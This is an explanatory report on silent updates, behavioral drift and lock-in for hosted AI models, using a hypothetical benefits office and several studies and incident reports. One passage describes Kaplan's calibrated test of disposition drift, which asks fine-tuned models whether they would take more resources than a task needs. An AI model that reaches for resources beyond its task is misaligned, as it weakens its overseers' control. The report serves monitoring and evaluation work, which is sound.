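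In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer that used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions feared that even minor changes would put its whole system at risk. Its case is weaker than it looks because it had built that system on a preview model, and Google's developer forum advises against using preview models for business.

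Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI shuts them down when it shuts down the base model, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers of its self-service fine-tuning can no longer create new ones. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on its own notes would need another way to adapt the successor, and would have to measure error rates again.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both the old and new models before they switch, which is possible only until the old model is retired. The benefits office should therefore save the old model's summaries of a fixed set of letters before that date. Published safety tests also lose some of their value after retirement, since Abraham and Bucknall count a test as traceable only if outsiders can still request the version it examined. If a claimant challenges a decision from the previous year, the office can produce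 the summary it stored, but it can't run the model again to find out whether a slightly different letter would have led to a different summary.

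## Silent updates

A model can change while it stays available. The provider might adjust a safety filter or point the model's name at a newer version, and the benefits office would get different summaries even though it had changed nothing itself. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update if the change materially affects what users see and nobody discloses it publicly. A disclosure counts only if it ties the change to a named version and a date, so a general remark that a model has improved is not enough.

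### Other reasons why answers change

Providers disclose some changes to pinned models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on November 3, 2026, that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. Such watermarks usually shift word choice slightly, so a customer's summaries may have changed, but the customer could find out why. Disclosure can also come late. On October 20, Anthropic announced that one of its agent products had been following customers' web-search settings since October 6.

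Moving an alias to a new snapshot is a silent update only if the provider doesn't disclose the move. Anthropic's *Models overview* used to warn customers that aliases typically moved within a week of a new snapshot's release, but it didn't give a date.

A serving fault is a mistake in the system that runs the model. Abraham and Bucknall's definition doesn't mention intent, so a fault that the provider keeps quiet about, or hasn't noticed, could fit it. The remedies differ, though, because a provider can announce a planned change in advance but not a bug it hasn't found.

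Some variation in a model's answers is ordinary randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. It set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each text fragment, to zero. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 fragments, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

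The main cause was the load on the server. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the chips round their sums. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to remove this effect and got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Few hosts are likely to accept that slowdown for all their customers. If the benefits office sends the same letter twice and gets two different summaries, it can't conclude that the model has changed. It would need statistical tests to find out.

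### Weights, system and product

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a provider can alter by further training or by storing them at lower precision. The system layer includes the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing, the documents and tools the model can use, the computing allowed for each answer, and the program that splits text into fragments. The surface layer is the product people use. A chatbot may run a different version from the API under the same name, or switch models mid-conversation. According to Abraham and Bucknall, current rules concentrate on the weights, although many changes happen in the system around them.

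Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got worse in spring 2026 while the model weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to shorten waiting times. A bug introduced on March 26 kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

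Anthropic had told users in the product about the first change, so not all of this was silent. But it did not publish a full explanation until April 23, seven weeks after that change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said, "A month to get this out is crummy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

Customers who sent requests straight to the model through the API were unaffected. The benefits office is more like a Claude Code user, because its summaries come through a supplier's product. If the supplier added a similar limit to keep summaries short, the model might drop the sentence in which a claimant mentions suicide. The change would not appear in the model provider's change log, because the supplier would have made it.

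### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much an outsider can learn about such changes. It has 29 questions for providers and four for hosts. One person scored nine providers and seven hosts from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study.

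| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Allows benchmarking under its terms | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

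Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The criterion hosts most often missed concerned the precision at which they run a model.

No one independently rescored the providers, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the authors searched for counterexamples before accepting it. The scorecard measures disclosure, so it can't show how many silent updates took place, and a provider with a poor score may rarely change its models.

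OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but API customers request snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't match one set of names to the other. Anthropic comes closest to making this link, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the report's figures are the highest results from several internal versions. Even if a report gave the exact name, customers would have to trust the provider, which also supplies the model name returned with each answer. The benefits office therefore couldn't prove to an auditor that the model reading its letters had passed the published safety tests.

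### One name, ten models

The alias deepseek-chat is a hard case for the definition. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives the date and version of all ten releases behind that name from May 17, 2024, to December 1, 2025, so the changes were not silent in the strict sense. But customers who kept using the name got each new model whether they wanted it or not.

The notice was also little help for planning. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an email dated August 22, one day after the date in the log, told developers that the API "has been fully upgraded" to version 3.1. Most entries in the log describe improvements, such as better Chinese writing or higher test scores. Customers whose own tasks had got worse would have had to find that out themselves.

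If the benefits office had used deepseek-chat and restarted its 16 weeks of tests at every release, it would have finished before the next release only once in those nineteen months. Those tests would have ended on July 14, 2025, and the approved model would have been replaced 38 days later. The shortest interval between releases was a week.

In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that the name would stop working on July 24, but it has continued the practice under other names. It retired its V4 Flash model on September 10 and now sends requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. DeepSeek describes this as a temporary measure for compatibility, and it prevents an outage. But deepseek-v4-flash looks like the name of a fixed version, and an office that approved V4 might prefer an error message to summaries from a model it never tested.

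### Content hashes

A host can tie a name to one exact version. Replicate, a company that runs models for other developers, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. Changing even one digit of the weights produces a different code, and old versions remain available under their old codes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who writes down the code can later check that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one it tested. None of the other companies they examined offered this.

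Replicate's method is good evidence that the missing link is technically possible, but a remote customer can't inspect Replicate's servers and still has to trust the company to run the version it asked for. Replicate also doesn't use the method for every model. Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 popular models that customers call without specifying a version and that the company keeps updated to the latest one. They include Google's Veo 3, a video model whose weights Replicate probably doesn't hold. A host can't calculate a code from files it doesn't have, so for closed models the provider would have to publish one.

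### Whether pinning a snapshot is enough

Anthropic used to recommend dated snapshots in production "to ensure consistent behavior". In August 2025, three faults in its systems made some answers worse, and pinning a snapshot did not protect customers. Claude Sonnet 4, the most affected model, had only one snapshot, so customers who pinned it used the same weights on the same servers as those who used its alias.

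Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, when about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad results repeatedly while others got none.

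Anthropic introduced the other two faults in late August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. One put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next fragment of text because of a hidden bug in the program that translates the model's calculations for those chips. That fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

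Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), gave customers the dates of the faults only on September 9, five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic had been slow to find the faults itself. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the relevant conversations. User complaints exposed the problem. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live system.

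The supplier's choice of host would have affected the number of misrouted letters more than its choice of model name. If the supplier used Anthropic's own API, about 80 of the benefits office's 10,000 daily letters would have gone to the wrong servers at the initial rate of 0.8%. On Amazon's service, the peak rate of 0.18% would have misrouted 18 letters a day. On Google's cloud, the rate stayed below 0.0004%, or less than one letter in 25 working days. Not every misrouted letter would have had a bad summary, but the office couldn't have known which ones to check, because a clerk would notice Thai characters but probably not a missing detail.

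Pinning is still worth doing because Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model name fixed, which rules out the largest planned changes. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model still starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change to the infrastructure.

Outsiders can rarely confirm that a model was silently updated. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a sign of a silent change. This is weak evidence because they used the web interface, where they couldn't pin a version, and ran each prompt only three to five times. They acknowledge that new weights, safety policies, the serving system or chance can produce such a difference.

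### Reasons for changing a model without notice

The best reason to update a model without notice is to stop misuse. If a provider learns that people can trick its model into writing attack code, it can't leave the gap open for the 16 weeks a benefits office needs for testing, and advance notice would tell attackers what to try while it still works. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted the web addresses that its hosted agents may open, to reduce the risk of someone stealing data through them. The restriction was already in force when the release note appeared. Repairs are urgent too. Nobody would have wanted Anthropic to wait before removing the stray Thai characters, although the repair was itself a change to a live system.

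A weaker reason is that customers would ignore notices if they got too many. Anthropic's release notes have entries for 24 separate days between September 22 and November 9, 2026, and very few would matter to an office that summarizes letters. That's an argument for sorting notices by component so that customers can subscribe to the ones that affect them.

Providers also change systems to save money or speed up answers, and keeping these changes quiet hurts them too. Nolan reports that during the Claude Code complaints, many users suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic said it never degrades its models on purpose, but users had no way to check.

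Urgency can justify telling customers about a change on the day it happens or shortly afterwards, but not keeping it from them altogether. A provider can say which component changed, when it changed and which harmless requests it may disrupt, without explaining how a new filter works. Anthropic did much the same when it brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier. A warning that a filter now blocks more text about self-harm would be enough for the benefits office to send letters that mention it straight to a clerk.

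### Permission to test

Customers who aren't told about changes have to test for them, and their contracts may restrict that testing. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, a Canadian developer, bars use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it publishes enough about its models to have come second on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products.

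Those five clauses are unlikely to be a problem for a benefits office that tests its own letters, since it isn't building a rival model. Explicit bans are more worrying, such as Cohere's and that of the hosting company Together AI, which prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Researchers and software suppliers are more exposed than the office. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, which could require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Without waiting for that, a buyer can ask for a contract term allowing it to test the service at any time and share the results with its auditors.

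### What a change-notice clause could require

Abraham and Bucknall also propose three triggers that would oblige a provider to act. They wrote the triggers for regulators, and the thresholds are only illustrative, but a buyer could adapt the triggers for a contract. The last column of the table applies them to the benefits office.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Provider's duty | Benefits office's response |
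|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation | Repeat the 16-week approval |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation | Rerun its tests on saved letters |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar part | Log and disclose it within a set period | Decide whether letters are affected, then test a sample |

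The component trigger is probably the most useful to a customer, because a provider knows when it has edited a prompt and nobody has to measure anything. A public log of these changes would have included the line that limited Claude Code's answers and the load-balancing change of August 29, 2025. Anthropic's own engineers didn't immediately connect the load-balancing change with the complaints that followed, and a dated entry might have helped customers do so. The drift trigger is easier to game, since a provider could tune its model to the agreed prompts and let it drift on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts. The office could also keep its own test letters private.

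A workable clause would treat planned and urgent changes differently. For a planned change, the supplier would give advance notice and keep the old version running while the office tests the new one. For an urgent change, it would send a notice within a day or so, stating the time of the change, the component affected and the expected effect. The office would also need the right to end the contract without penalty if a change made the service unsuitable.

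The office's contract is with its software supplier, which can't promise more than the provider or host has promised it. A small supplier on standard terms may have little to pass on, but it can at least commit to forwarding every notice it receives and to announcing changes to its own instructions, which it fully controls.

The office also has to act on the notice. Chishti and colleagues recommend a gate that blocks an update until it passes separate tests for each kind of risk. That works for a new snapshot, which the office can decline for a while. When the provider has already changed the live system, the gate can only stop the office from using the summaries. The clerks would then have to read the letters themselves, unless the old version was still running or a second model was ready to take over.

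## Behavioral drift and how to detect it

Behavioral drift is a measurable change over time in how a hosted model answers the same inputs. A model can answer the same input in several ways, so a tester has to compare how often each version gives each possible answer. If the old version left a fact out of 2% of its summaries and the current one does so in 4%, the model has drifted, even though most summaries are still complete.

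A change in the inputs can look like drift. Suppose the benefits office's model omits a fact from 1% of typed letters and 6% of handwritten ones. If handwritten letters grow from a fifth of the mail to two-fifths, the overall rate rises from 2% to 3%, even though the model hasn't changed. The office can rule this out by testing the model on the same saved letters every time.

Drift also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. The model may still do the task when asked differently. New instructions can then repair the service, but until someone writes them, the clerks get summaries as poor as if the ability were gone.

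### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest measure is the share of test cases on which two versions produce different outcomes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) calls this the mismatch and compares only the final answers, because two versions may word the same answer differently. For the benefits office, the outcome could be whether a summary includes every required fact.

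Mismatch, the share of answers that differ between two versions of a model, can reveal large changes even when accuracy is steady. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between its March and June 2023 versions, and 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The newer versions corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

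A change in a model's answers means little until the tester knows how often a single version's answers vary between runs. GPT-3.5's March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of a set of opinion-poll questions. When Chen and his co-authors ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Chance alone therefore couldn't explain the 27% difference between versions.

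Rare errors are harder to see this way. If a model has a 2% chance of omitting a fact from each letter, two runs of the same model will disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of letters. If the rate doubles to 4%, the old and new versions will disagree on 5.8%. Because disagreement rises by only about two percentage points when the errors double, the office would do better to count the omissions directly.

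### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen and colleagues became the standard reference on drift because some of their differences were very large.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
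| Code that is correct once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The study that found the fall from 52% to 10% compared two dated snapshots, so it measured the difference between disclosed versions. Chishti and colleagues wrongly cite the fall as a change that came without a new version.

The code results show how a better model can break a service. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, more of the programs were correct than in March. A supplier's software that expects a payment deadline in a fixed place could fail in the same way if the model began to put a friendly sentence before the date.

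The drop in accuracy on prime numbers drew most of the attention, but it was the weakest evidence of decline. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only primes. They added 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking, since the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the study showed a change in behavior but gave no evidence of lost capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

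Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composites, and the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table come from that balanced set. A model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50% on it, so the March version must have been doing more than that. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen's team drew theirs at random, and about half of such numbers are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot composites with small factors. It did so by following the instruction to think step by step. The June version ignored that instruction, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. That is still a change in behavior, and the study didn't test whether a different prompt would have restored the old score.

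The distinction matters less for a service in daily use than the argument implies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that the two kinds of change can affect users in very similar ways, since software built on the old behavior may break.

### Comparing two samples of text

Measuring mismatch requires an extractable outcome, such as yes or no. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the full text of the answers in a four-step test.

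1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects answers to them from a reference model and from the service under test. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers per side.
2. For every two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same fragment of text.
3. The program averages these counts among the reference answers (A), among the service's answers (B), and between the two groups (C), and then calculates A + B − 2C. If both sides come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. If two answers from the same side usually share 20 fragments and two from opposite sides share 17, the result is 6.
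4. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups, repeats the calculation many times, and counts how often a shuffle gives a result at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the two sides differ.

The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model on the tester's own machines. For a closed model, it can be earlier answers from the same service, so the office would need to save a few hundred of them on the day it approves the service.

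In simulations, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as watermarks and lower numerical precision. It did much worse when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, a common and fairly mild way to save computing resources.

In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models, counting each model served by each host as one endpoint. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the published model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider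 saw the results before publication.

A model can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a coding task, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the change in accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that on smaller models the test often had only about 5% power to detect lower precision, which is no better than guessing, and that two honest hosts running the same model could look quite different because their software differed. The office would learn that something had changed since the approval date but would still have to find out whether it mattered.

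Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare models in *You've Changed* using features of their text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They had several models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and a standard statistical test on those features could tell the models apart. Most of their comparisons were between different OpenAI models, which are easier to tell apart than one model before and after a small update. Their method could pick up a shift in tone that no single summary would reveal.

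### Hourly alarms

Full-text tests cost too much to run every hour, so two studies led by Timothée Chauvin of the University of Rennes examine only the first token (a fragment of text) of an answer. Some services return the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates for each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

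The researchers could not confirm the changes. Of the providers they asked, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or serving software. The probabilities it needs are also returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts.

The second method needs only the model's answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first fragments of an answer are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same one. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public change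 log of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

At that price the alarm is worth having, but the office might not be able to run it. The supplier's product probably won't accept a single-character prompt or let a customer set the temperature, so the supplier would have to run the alarm and pass on the result. If the alarm goes off, that is a reason to run a proper test on real letters.

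### Calibrating the measurement

A test that finds no drift may be too weak to detect it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore checks the test before relying on it. He first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, then creates drift of known strength and checks that the test finds it. He also states the smallest change the test would usually detect, which is 2.8 times the standard error (the typical random error in the measured difference). When the test finds nothing, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

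Kaplan created drift by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the preferred answer about one percentage point less often than a model trained only on good advice, a difference too small to count. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. The training had changed the model, but reasoning kept most of that change out of its answers.

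Suppliers sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the benefits office should test with the reasoning setting its live service uses, and again if that setting changes. Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers. If the office takes its baseline from one server on one afternoon, it could mistake ordinary variation for drift.

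Most of the random error in his comparisons came from the models, and little from the AI system that scored the replies. The benefits office would probably learn more by checking additional letters once than by having two clerks check each letter. It could also copy the known doses by deleting the deadline from 50 good summaries, mixing them in with the rest and counting how many the checkers catch.

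### One snapshot, opposite results

A pinned model snapshot seems to have changed during a study published in June 2026. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge a second model's answers. The second model answered questions using various strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence, and a program made it favor the strategies the judge preferred. Liu measured how far habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May, eight runs gave an average score of 1.18, all with strong carry-over. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly zero. Liu wrote that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

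Chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference, even with only eight runs in each group. But the statistics show only that the two batches differed. All eight June runs used the same procedure and route to the model, so a fault in either would have affected all of them, and more runs done the same way wouldn't have ruled that out.

The exact zeros point to such a fault. Each score compares two rounds of training in which the program picks strategies at random, so a small difference should remain even without any carry-over. Eight exact zeros suggest that the program never updated its preferences, perhaps because it couldn't read the judge's replies. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes another all-zero GPT-4o result as a "data artifact".

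Liu also reached GPT-4o indirectly, through api2d, a proxy service between the customer and OpenAI. On June 27, Liu called the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the strong carry-over returned, with an average score of 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks. A simpler explanation is that the proxy or Liu's program had a fault, or that the proxy quietly substituted another model. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, though it could still have changed in 2026.

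The study is therefore poor evidence of a silent update by OpenAI. It's still a useful warning for an office whose summaries suddenly change, because any company between the office and the provider may be at fault. Sending the same letters through a second route on the same day, and keeping the raw replies, would help find the fault.

Changes in behavior are less surprising when a model is accessed through an alias. Kaplan describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested a ChatGPT-5 alias twice, two months apart. In the second test, long conversations showed the opposite balance between harmful and helpful behavior.

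### How many letters to test

Suppose the benefits office wants to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of summaries that omit a fact. At 10,000 letters a day, that would mean 400 incomplete summaries instead of 200. The office accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, gives a formula for comparing two such rates. It multiplies the random scatter in the two rates by a factor for the chosen risks, and divides by the square of the difference. For the office, the factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², so the number of letters per version is:

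(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The paper gives a version that tests only for worsening, which would need about 900 letters. With the larger number, the office could also detect an improvement. The number of letters needed rises quickly as the change to be detected gets smaller.

| Rise in omitted facts | Letters needed per version |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 10% | About 135 |
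| From 2% to 6% | About 375 |
| From 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| From 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |

Both versions can summarize the same letters, so the clerks would read 1,140 letters, a little over half of what they can read in a day, and check two summaries of each. The test would still miss one in five real doublings. If the office ran the test every week on an unchanged model, it would get two or three false alarms a year.

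The calculation covers all kinds of letters. If one in a hundred is urgent, a random sample of 1,140 would include only about eleven urgent letters, too few to show whether the model has begun to miss signs of suicide risk. The office would need a separate set of urgent letters, and at 100 urgent letters a day, collecting 1,140 would take more than eleven working days.

### Release gates and what they miss

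*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends using a frozen set of important cases and past failures for a release gate, which blocks a new version until it passes the tests. The deployer reruns the set whenever the provider, model version, instructions or underlying documents change. The new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word, but they mustn't contain new factual errors or leak more private data.

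The deployer also has to decide what counts as a pass. Chishti and colleagues write the rules as a contract with separate thresholds. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may break a security rule. They say they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. *AgentAssay* adds a sensible condition that a gate should fail a version only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

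A single changed answer may be due to chance, and one overall score can miss a change that affects only some cases, so *CASPER* (2026) follows earlier work by Ma and colleagues in evaluating groups of similar cases. The benefits office could group its letters into handwritten ones, appeals, changes of address and those that mention self-harm.

Published trials suggest that gates catch large faults. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety rules from a system that handles customer tickets, and the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points. The gate blocked that version and another with a much smaller planted fault. But each test set had only 60 cases. With 60 letters, the benefits office would expect about one omission at the old rate and two at the doubled rate, and it couldn't tell those rates apart.

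*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, no version that passed the gate had to be rolled back later. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because four weeks is short and the team judged later behavior by the gate's own criteria. A version with a fault that those criteria didn't cover would have counted as a success.

The choice of test cases can matter more than the number. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined AI-written repairs to programs after a change in the software they relied on. A check that used typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change cut this to 6.5%. If a release note says that a filter now treats text about self-harm differently, an office should therefore add several letters that mention self-harm to its tests. It can't do this for a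 silent update, because no note describes the change.

Even if the new version catches all 100 urgent letters in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%, or three urgent letters a day.

Gates miss intermittent faults. When Anthropic's routing error sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, a test with 1,140 letters would have hit those servers about nine times. Even if all those summaries had been incomplete, the omission rate would have risen only from 2% to about 2.8%, too little for the test to detect reliably. A gate that runs only when someone announces a new version also misses unannounced changes.

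The office therefore also needs to sample the live service. If clerks read 50 random letters in full each day and compared them with the summaries, they would need 23 working days to check 1,140 letters. By then a doubled omission rate would have produced about 4,600 extra incomplete summaries. Checking 250 letters a day would cut the wait to five days and use an eighth of the clerks' reading capacity. Because the sampled letters would be new each time, the office would also have to rerun its saved letters to find out whether the model or the mail had changed.

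## Lock-in and switching costs

If the benefits office's tests show that its summaries have got worse, it may want another supplier but stay with the current one because it can't justify the cost of leaving. Economists call this a switching cost. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) says it arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another.

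Lock-in, which means staying with a supplier only because of that cost, is easily confused with three other things.

- Dependence means that the service stops when the model stops. An office that could change between two approved models in an afternoon would still depend on AI, but neither supplier would have it locked in.
- Market concentration means that a few companies make most of the sales. A standard index of it adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so two equal companies score 5,000 and five score 2,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the index for hosted models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. New customers have more choice as a result, but an office that has already built its service still has to pay to move it.
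- Loyalty to a better product means that the office would choose the same supplier again even if it had built nothing yet.

It is hard to tell from repeat purchases alone whether customers are locked in or loyal. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the theory, cites a study in which households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Changing cereal takes almost no work, so that figure probably reflects taste or habit. The survey also cites a study of US federal agencies in the 1970s, which tended to buy mainframe computers from the company they already used, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons. Switching costs are a more plausible explanation for the agencies' choices than for the households'.

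### When switching pays

Suppose a rival's model would be worth g dollars a month more to the office, counting both a lower price and better summaries. The office gains by moving if

g × H > S

where H is the number of months the advantage will last and S is the switching cost. An incumbent can therefore charge up to S ÷ H a month more than an equally good rival before the customer has a reason to leave. If S is $600,000 and H is 24 months, that is $25,000 a month.

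Buyers may get some of this money back in advance. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for a customer who will buy twice and would incur a switching cost S by changing sellers. The seller that wins the first sale can charge its cost plus S for the second, because the rival won't sell below cost. Both sellers foresee this, so they bid the first price down to cost minus S. If the service costs $700,000 to supply each time and S is $600,000, the customer pays $100,000 and then $1.3 million, the same total as without switching costs. Klemperer doubts that buyers usually do this well. Sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of discounts, and most models predict that switching costs raise profits, although he concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

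For the benefits office, $25,000 a month is far more than the model costs. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a letter and its instructions take 2,000 tokens and the summary takes 300, then 210,000 letters a month cost about $5,900. The provider could charge more than five times as much before the office would save money by switching to an equally good rival at today's price. Even a free rival would save the office only $141,000 over the 24 months, less than a quarter of S.

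Public price lists limit this power, because a provider that charges everyone the same can't raise prices for existing customers without putting off new ones. Farrell and Klemperer expect the sharpest increases where sellers can tell the two groups apart. Sellers can do this through individually negotiated contracts. Amazon can also do it with the old models on which it may raise prices, because new customers can't use them. An old model may cost more per user to run when few people use it, but the remaining users are also the ones who haven't managed to leave.

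A provider can also overcharge a customer without raising its price. Du estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, so an incumbent need only cut its price more slowly than its rivals do. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit locked-in buyers through low quality as easily as through high prices. The provider of a hosted model might lower its numerical precision or give less notice before retiring it, and neither change would appear on an invoice.

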